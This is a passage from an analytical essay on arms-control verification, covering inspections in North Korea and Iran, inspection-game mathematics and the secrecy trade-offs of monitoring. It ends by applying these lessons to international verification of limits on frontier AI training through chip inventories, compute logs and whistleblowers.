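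North Korea has kept building. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, told its board on 18 November that an extension to the older Yongbyon plant, begun in mid-September, was "externally complete" by late October.

The exterior of an enrichment plant reveals little about how the centrifuges inside are running. Financial News (2026) reported that the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they work or how much of the time they run. Outside estimates of output depend on assumptions about all three. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that VERTIC, a British group that studies verification, put North Korea's capacity at about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, or about 13 significant quantities if the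 uranium is 90 per cent uranium-235.

Steam is one clue to plutonium production. Reprocessing plants need it to remove unwanted fission products from their solutions, and it is visible in images. From signs like this, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives four to six kilograms of plutonium as a reasonable estimate for a recent reprocessing campaign.

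Estimates of North Korea's arsenal also vary. Grossi spoke in April of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026), while the Federation of American Scientists estimated about 60 in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. In 1992, inspectors inside the country detected a plutonium discrepancy that may have been as small as a few grams.

The IAEA does not count monitoring a country from outside as safeguards. In a footnote to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), it said that it had not implemented safeguards in North Korea and so could not draw any conclusion about the country.

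### Iran's stockpile before the strikes

Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002. After several years of argument and UN sanctions, Iran made a deal in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It agreed to keep no more than about 200 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, and to let inspectors monitor the workshops that made its centrifuges. It also began applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors found that it largely kept to the limits until 2019, the year after President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran then exceeded one limit after another.

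Meanwhile, in a separate dispute about past activity, the IAEA had been asking Iran since 2019 to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the centrifuge workshops. Two months later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure what came out. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the cap under the old deal. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60 per cent material, and analysts estimated those 8 kg from the plants' past operating records.

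Those 440.9 kg contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than ten significant quantities, and most of the enrichment work is already done. By the standard formula, producing one significant quantity of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes more than 5,000 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort. Starting from 60 per cent uranium takes only about 60 units, provided the operators accept leftovers that are still 20 per cent enriched. A very small hidden plant would therefore be enough to finish the enrichment.

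### Eighteen months without a count

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning and the visit never happened. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety.

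On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that cooperation partly resumed that autumn. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would resume, and by early November Iran had allowed eleven inspections at sites that the strikes had missed. It did not let inspectors into the bombed sites or report what had happened to the material there. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

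In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked for access. Iran replied that the tunnels and the new enrichment plant had both come under attack. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi attended American–Iranian talks in Geneva that month, the last of them on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

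Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station at the start of June, but not to the other declared facilities. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November that it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, what state it was in or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the tunnel network.

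The board met the following week. Grossi told members that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at Bushehr, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The four countries said Grossi had repeatedly made clear that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

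### Iran's reasons

Iran says a country under attack cannot be expected to allow normal inspections. It told the IAEA in February that the strikes and continuing threats had made such inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and inconsistent with its essential security. Its foreign ministry spokesman said in September that Iran had committed no violation, and that what others called non-compliance resulted from the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the 2025 law cited the IAEA's failure to condemn those attacks. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

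The attacks cannot have caused the non-compliance the board found, because the board made its finding the day before the first bombs fell, and the finding concerned sites that Iran had never declared. Physical danger does not fully explain Iran's conduct either. Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, yet admitted inspectors there in June. Its agreement also obliges it to send a written account of its uranium without delay, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged tunnel.

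But such an account would also be a list of targets. If Iran truthfully reported how many cylinders were in a certain tunnel, the two countries that had bombed Iran twice might do so again. Grossi's view that the sites are technically accessible does not address that fear. Iraq objected to intrusive searches in the 1990s for a similar reason, because it feared for Saddam's life. Arms-control verification depends on the inspected state believing that an honest declaration will make it safer, and Iran has grounds to doubt that. Iran may also be using that doubt as an excuse to keep its nuclear options open, and outsiders would see the same refusals either way.

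### Four ways to respond

| Response | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Security Council | 1993: an appeal without penalties. 2003: no action | 2006: binding demands. 2026: a meeting, with vetoes likely to block sanctions |
| Sanctions | From 2006, after the first test | 2006–2010; suspended under the 2015 deal, restored in 2025 |
| Negotiated deal | 1994–2002: plutonium production frozen | 2015: low stockpile and wider inspections; broke down from 2018 |
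| Force | Considered in 1994, not used | 2025 and 2026: enrichment plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

A report to the Security Council has little force unless the permanent members agree. In 2006 Russia and China voted for demands on Iran and then for sanctions. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, with both countries opposed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports their argument that the decision had no legal basis and describes Council action as unlikely. The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi appealed for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because of the permanent members' vetoes.

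This difficulty would be worse in a reflection period if the states with vetoes were also the ones most able to break the rules. The Council has at least tried to restrain North Korea and Iran, but it could not pass a resolution against a permanent member that vetoed it.

Sanctions alone did not stop either programme. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013 while the Council was adding penalties. Sanctions did make a deal more attractive to Iran, whose oil exports had fallen by more than half when it began serious negotiations, although American and European measures against its oil and banks probably did more than the UN's. They had less effect on North Korea, which traded little with the outside world except through China and already had a bomb it wanted to keep by the time the Council acted.

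The deals have the best record of the four, at least while they lasted. Inspectors could confirm that Yongbyon was idle for eight years and that Iran's stockpile stayed small for more than three. Each agreement broke down after a new American president who thought less of it took office. Washington was not the only side at fault, since North Korea was also working on enrichment and Iran had left questions about its past unanswered. Still, a reflection period of even one century would have to survive perhaps a dozen changes of leader in every major power.

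Force also had some effect. The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iranian officials have said that Iran is no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived, as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February. The agency's next reports came three months later, after a second war, and showed very little change, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

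Earlier attacks had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, before it had started up. Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Saddam from a hesitant programme into a determined secret one, the programme that inspectors missed. Israel destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. But Syria had cleared the site by the time IAEA inspectors arrived the next year, and the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

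### Whether force destroyed what the inspectors knew

Inspectors in Iran had what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of measurements, seals, cameras and visits showing that the uranium they had measured was still there. Once that record breaks, they have to find and measure everything again. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

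The strikes caused the break in inspections. Until the night before them, inspectors were working in Iran, had measured 98 per cent of the most sensitive stock and were due to visit the new plant. Some knowledge had already been lost, because Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in 2021 and nobody outside the country knew how many centrifuges it had made since. Iran is also responsible for how long the gap has lasted, at least in the calmer months. But without the strikes Iran would probably not have passed the law suspending cooperation, and its refusals before June 2025 had not kept inspectors away from the enriched uranium.

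Defenders of the strikes could reply that knowing about a stockpile does not stop a government from using it, and point to North Korea as proof. In December 2002, inspectors at Yongbyon knew exactly how many rods were under their seals, but that made no difference once they had to leave. The argument has some force, because Iran's plants could have turned its uranium into weapon-grade material within weeks, perhaps too quickly for governments to agree on a response. But the strikes have left those governments relying on satellite pictures and intelligence to judge how close Iran is to a bomb, much as they did with Iraq in 2002.

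If inspectors got back in, they could compare the old measurements with whatever is left, but the bombing has made any discrepancy much harder to interpret. Suppose they recovered 399 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 42 kg, less than a tenth of the total, would contain about one significant quantity. It might be in crushed cylinders under a collapsed tunnel or in a small plant that nobody has found, and Iran could not easily prove it was under the tunnel.

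## How much checking deters, and what it costs in secrecy

Iran broke the limits of the 2015 deal in plants that inspectors were visiting, so it must have expected them to notice. Iklé's article helps explain this, because a government considers the consequences of getting caught as well as the chance. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) treated part of the problem as a game between an inspector and a possible cheat, and calculated how inspectors who can make only a few visits should spread them over many production lines or seismic events. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid for similar studies in the 1960s, and mathematicians now call the models inspection games.

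### When cheating does not pay

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes the simplest version. A state that keeps the agreement gets 0. A state that cheats and gets away with it gains *G*, and one that gets caught loses *L*. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, a cheat can expect

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This is below zero, so cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

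If *G* = *L*, the threshold is 0.5, so inspectors need to catch only slightly more than half of all violations. If *G* = 99 and *L* = 1, the threshold is 0.99. Detection has to be closer to certain when the prize is more decisive.

Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check only one passenger in twenty, and Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula. Cheating during a reflection period could bring much larger gains. A country that seized the solar system's resources while everyone else waited might become too strong for anyone to punish, which would make *G* enormous and *L* tiny.

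Weak responses also raise the threshold. If *G* = 10 and *L* = 40, the threshold is 0.2. But if the state thinks other governments will act on only one violation in ten, its expected loss falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 0.71. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If so, the real penalties are smaller than they look, and inspectors have to catch a larger share of violations to deter cheating. Inspection will not deter a state that expects to keep its new weapon and escape serious punishment.

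Officials have often complained that these models treat a state as a possible cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that showing a state has good reason to comply requires working out what it would gain by cheating. A bigger problem is that nobody can put reliable numbers on *G* and *L*, so the formula is more useful for comparing agreements than for planning inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), for example, compares a total ban on nuclear weapons with a limit of a hundred. The ban needs closer monitoring, because a first secret bomb makes a great difference to a state that is allowed none, while a few extra add little to an arsenal of a hundred.

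### Detection before the breakout time ends

Only detections that come before the breakout time ends should count towards *p*, because a penalty after that may not matter. Suppose inspectors visit a plant every 30 days and always notice a violation, but the state needs only ten days to finish its weapon. If it starts just after they leave, it will finish about 20 days before they return, and *p* is zero. If the inspectors instead come on random days, with one chance in 30 each day, they have a 29 per cent chance of arriving in time. To raise that to 99 per cent, they would need more than one chance in three each day. Other governments would also need some of those ten days to respond.

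Lengthening the breakout time may be easier. If it were 100 days, the same random visits would catch the violation 97 per cent of the time. The 2015 deal with Iran took this approach by limiting the country to small amounts of uranium at low enrichment, which take longer to turn into a bomb.

A state can also exploit knowing how many visits are left. Suppose inspectors may make one visit a year, a violation takes a month, and the state can see them come and go. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the inspectors should choose the month at random. If *G* = *L*, his formulas put the chance of a visit at 1/13 for each month from January to November and 2/13 for December. Even so, a state that waits for the visit and then cheats will succeed 11 times out of 13. If the inspectors commit to the random schedule in advance, the state has no reason to cheat before the visit,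 but it can cheat safely afterwards. Inspectors with a yearly quota, such as New START's 18 inspections, should therefore avoid using up all their visits early.

Von Stengel also considered a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the thief gains most from the one that completes a bomb. The best inspection schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so inspectors can follow it even though they would not know that number.

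### When most alarms are false

More checking also produces more false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 places, one of which is hiding a violation. Their test detects a real violation 95 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of innocent places. The 999 innocent places will produce about 50 alarms, so about one alarm in 51 will be real.

Inspectors can fix this by rechecking the suspicious places with a different method. The table assumes that every round has the same error rates and the errors are independent.

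| Round | Places checked | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |
| Second | 51 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Third | 3.4 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 87% |

All three rounds together take only about 5 per cent more checks than the first alone. However, a violation goes undetected if any one round misses it, so the chance of catching it falls from 95 to 86 per cent. If the gain from a violation is so large that deterrence requires a 90 per cent chance of detection, the later checks have to be more sensitive than the first.

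The errors in repeated checks must also be independent. An analyst who reads the same seismic record twice will probably make the same mistake twice, so the test-ban network also measures xenon. The dispute over Lop Nur has continued partly because nobody could send inspectors to make a second check.

Governments also have to accept the result of the second check. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors had unlimited access and a Scud is hard to overlook.

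False alarms also reduce the benefit of honesty. With 20 checks a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest state has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If other governments punished every alarm as a proven violation, the state would be wrongly punished in most years. Avenhaus includes the cost of false alarms in a second version of the game. When *G* = *L*, a 64 per cent chance of wrongful punishment raises the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.82.

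The number of false alarms depends on the number of checks. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 field activities a year, so a 5 per cent error rate would give it about 150 false alarms to follow up. If Bostrom's freedom tags covered eight billion people and the software misjudged only one wearer in 100,000 each day, the officers monitoring them would face 80,000 false alarms daily.

### Why states refuse inspections

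Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, when doing so could often produce the same balance of power for less money. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the inspectors would also see things that could help an enemy attack it.

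In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. An agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating is not worthwhile, as in the inspection game. The security requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own weapons, than keep the agreement. Together, these set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. If deterrence requires a 90 per cent chance of detection but the inspected state cannot safely allow more than 70 per cent, no agreement will work.

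If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the prize. Under perfect monitoring, if one side cheated, the other would learn of it immediately and could respond as well as it could have without a treaty, so it would be no worse off militarily. Both sides would save money as long as they complied.

In some cases, a state's own intelligence is enough and inspections are not needed. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, because nobody could build one without foreign spies and newspapers noticing. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but failed to agree. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so any limits would have needed inspections like those the Allies had carried out in defeated Germany. Britain objected because inspectors would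 have discovered how far its stocks of war material had run down. France was relying on a British guarantee against Germany and would have seen from this how little the guarantee was worth.

The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and factories. In the second round of talks, it proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

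Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show that the trade-off caused the spending. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq had been able to open up safely. Iraq had a reason to refuse access, since it feared for Saddam's life. But it gave inspectors prompt access in the months before the invasion, and they found no stocks of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded anyway. Perhaps the access came too late to change anyone's mind, or the war had other causes.

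One suggested remedy is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. But both sides would have to trust it, which may be difficult given that American intelligence officers worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams in Iraq. Managed access, another partial remedy, limits what even an untrustworthy inspector can see.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how many uses each has in the armed forces and the economy. The first depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between military and civilian use. The second matters because an inspector who examines a technology with many uses is likely to learn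 about other weapons or industries.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Fewest obstacles to agreement (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement needs intrusive inspections or a narrow scope (6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology) |
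| Many uses | Agreement relies on intelligence or tightly limited inspections (16 cases, including warships and tanks) | "Dead zone", where agreement is least likely (5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology) |

Arms control for satellites fell into the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so when the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but had no good way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. It also thought inspections could reveal too much about its other military and civilian uses of space, and three rounds of talks failed.

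Long-range missiles became easier to limit. In 1964 American analysts struggled to distinguish Soviet missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and quite different. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that followed, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the rockets. Both probably helped. If the change in the rockets mattered, states may sometimes be able to make a technology easier to check by keeping its civilian and military versions visibly different.

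This evidence is limited because Vaynman and Volpe judged each technology themselves and already knew which negotiations had failed. They also found no agreements in three of the six cases with few uses that were hard to recognise. They describe early rockets as consistent with their theory, and early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral.

Their scheme fits most of the inspection regimes tried so far. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military risk. Chemical weapons have few military uses, but industry uses chemistry everywhere, which helps explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets so carefully. Modern biotechnology has many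 uses and is hard to tell apart from weapons work, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

The test ban covers an event instead of a technology, and the seismic waves from a test reveal little else about the country where it took place. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could likewise regulate what people do with technologies in the dead zone instead of who has them. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. This would be a serious weakness in a reflection period, which is meant to prevent irreversible acts.

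Iran fits Vaynman and Volpe's account less well. They thought states could manage the risk of nuclear inspections because the information would mainly help an enemy target nuclear sites. Iran now has reason to fear such targeting. The technology has not changed since 2015, when Iran accepted unusually wide inspections, but Israel and the United States have shown they will bomb nuclear sites. How much openness a state can accept therefore depends on its enemies as well as on the technology.

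Secrecy also gives a cheating state a plausible excuse. North Korea said that its two suspected waste stores were unrelated military sites, and an honest state with real military secrets might have said the same.

### Counting treaties

During a two-day event in April 2026, two groups of researchers tried to measure the amount of verification in treaties. They used a database of arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden.

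In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: compliance checks by an independent body, self-reporting by states, consultation only between states about concerns, and no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. They also counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

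The 40 per cent figure does not mean that nobody could detect violations of those agreements. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for cooperative monitoring, but governments could still count each other's battleships. Tefera and colleagues list SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, although the superpowers monitored it with their own satellites. Their count for the 2000s may depend on how they treated agreements that use an existing inspectorate. The 2006 treaty that created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia, for example, requires its members to accept IAEA safeguards.

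In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. They based the scores on how many kinds of check each agreement has, how deep the access goes, whether inspections happen automatically, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and what the agreement provides about national technical means. They gave the first four more weight.

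| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Miars and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than the weapons' risk does. The three highest-scoring treaties were between Washington and Moscow, which both had the power and the incentive to demand strict checks.

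The researchers chose the weights themselves, although their online tool lets users change them. Some results are odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers from its leading members go anywhere on the continent at any time, yet it scores slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A high score also does not mean an agreement will last, since the Iran deal came fourth and began to break down after about three years.

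Vaynman's 2026 book offers a different political explanation. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. The INF Treaty seems to fit, because the Soviet Union dropped its long resistance to inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. But the deals with North Korea and Iran both collapsed after a new US president took office.

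## Applying the model to limits on AI training

People have worked out inspections in more detail for a halt to ever stronger AI than for any other restraint, though no treaty imposes such a halt yet. Interest has grown because some of the people building AI now want to slow it down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing the technology (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. That delay is short for a reflection period, but from the first year its inspectors would face the same problems as inspectors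 in a longer one.

### Chips in place of plutonium

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips. The chips gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers measure the computation used in arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations.

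Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months. Including servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

Just as a bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) needs chips that very few factories can make. According to the United Nations (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects.

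But the world has far more AI chips than any one plant has bombs' worth of plutonium. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them. The 32,000 needed for the run above are 0.2 per cent of the total, so an inventory that missed 1 per cent of the world's chips would miss enough for five such runs at once.

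Inspectors should be able to count AI chips more accurately than they can measure nuclear material at a reprocessing plant, since each chip is a separate object with a serial number. But they would also need to know how the chips are being used, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and serve customers the next. Inspectors of enrichment plants have a similar problem with centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for either reactors or weapons.

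Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, doubt that AI suits this kind of treaty. Past agreements limited things that states could define and count, whereas the danger of an AI model depends much more on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it may influence. This is a good argument against inspecting how people use AI. Like the nuclear test ban, a limit on training avoids some of this difficulty by forbidding an event, in this case one that takes a lot of equipment and electricity.

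### From the inventory to the interviews

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out one of the fullest verification schemes. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the building of superintelligence. They assume that governments strongly want to cooperate and that a cheater would have a state's resources.

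Verification would start with governments declaring their AI chips. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments gave access. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Later proposals go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on gathering chips into monitored facilities, and a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have members accept continuous checks on how declared clusters use their chips. A country could keep its chips for permitted work if it accepted supervision, much as NPT members may keep reactors.

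Satellites and electricity records could help find sites that a state had not declared. A 45-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, but a cheat could spread the chips over 32 buildings, each drawing 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small clusters. Satellite images also reveal little about what chips inside a building are doing, just as they reveal little about North Korea's centrifuges.

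At known sites, the operator keeps a log of what every chip does. Inspectors compare the log with the total chip-hours available to check whether enough are unaccounted for to hide a forbidden run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could begin doing this themselves. They would record each job's chips, hours, code and data, sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not, and publish the totals about every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen say the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

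The same percentage error can hide more at a larger site, a problem Miller also found at Rokkasho. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. A secret run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million of them, or 8 per cent, so a 6 per cent error would not quite hide it. At a site with a million chips, a 6 per cent error would hide seven such runs.

Inspectors can check whether the log is true by re-running a sample of the work. The operator saves snapshots of a model during training, along with the code and data used between them. The inspectors take one snapshot, repeat the declared steps and see whether they arrive at the next, allowing for small differences in how chips round numbers. If they choose 30 chip-hours at random from the smaller site and check the jobs they came from, they have about a 92 per cent chance of landing on the hidden run. At the larger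 site the chance is only 21 per cent, and they would need more than 370 samples to reach 95 per cent. They must also recognise that the records of the hidden run are fake, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run as an unsolved problem.

The re-running has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. Their most promising alternative needs no access to code. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange huge amounts of data after every step, but chips that answer customers mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the rest. The groups could then serve customers efficiently but could not easily combine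 for a large training run. This should need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it by looking at the cables. The method would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips. It may also miss reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because the attempts look much like serving customers.

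Finally, inspectors can interview staff, and governments can protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective, and both can expose almost any kind of violation. The defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme are a good precedent. A secret training run might involve dozens or hundreds of engineers, any of whom could report it. But if AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know.

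### How much is ready

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six layers, which they consider largely independent. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully. They reviewed the literature and consulted 18 experts, and considered only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
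|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip does | Open, well-tested designs, and their adoption by chipmakers |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Suitable taps, software to analyse the data, trusted places to run it |
| Sensors | Estimate total chip use from power and similar readings | Tests for faked work, tamper-proof enclosures |
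| Whistleblowers | Report violations from inside | Nothing technical; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Reveal inconsistencies between accounts | Nothing technical; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence without permission | Already in use; other countries may not believe it |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but states could probably evade the other three until engineers solve the problems listed. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that a small group of engineers was working on the technology.

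If each of the three human layers independently had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the combined chance would be 78 per cent. They are probably not fully independent, because a government that chooses loyal staff and watches them closely will defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and some of the foreign spying together. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that verification could cause harm by leaking sensitive information and concentrating power. They would limit it to large-scale computing, so it would not affect ordinary users.

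Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that secret work. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and building a neutral data centre that all sides have verified. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after the five years.

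Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because inspectors with wide access can often make up for missing technology. But they think the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. On these estimates, a government that wanted a halt next year would have to accept inspectors in its data centres, while one that could wait until the early 2030s might be able to rely on less intrusive devices.

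### What carries over from the IAEA

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), Christina Krawec reviews 24 IAEA verification tools and looks for an AI counterpart to each. She judges how technically difficult each counterpart would be, how much cooperation it would need, who would want it and how soon it could work.

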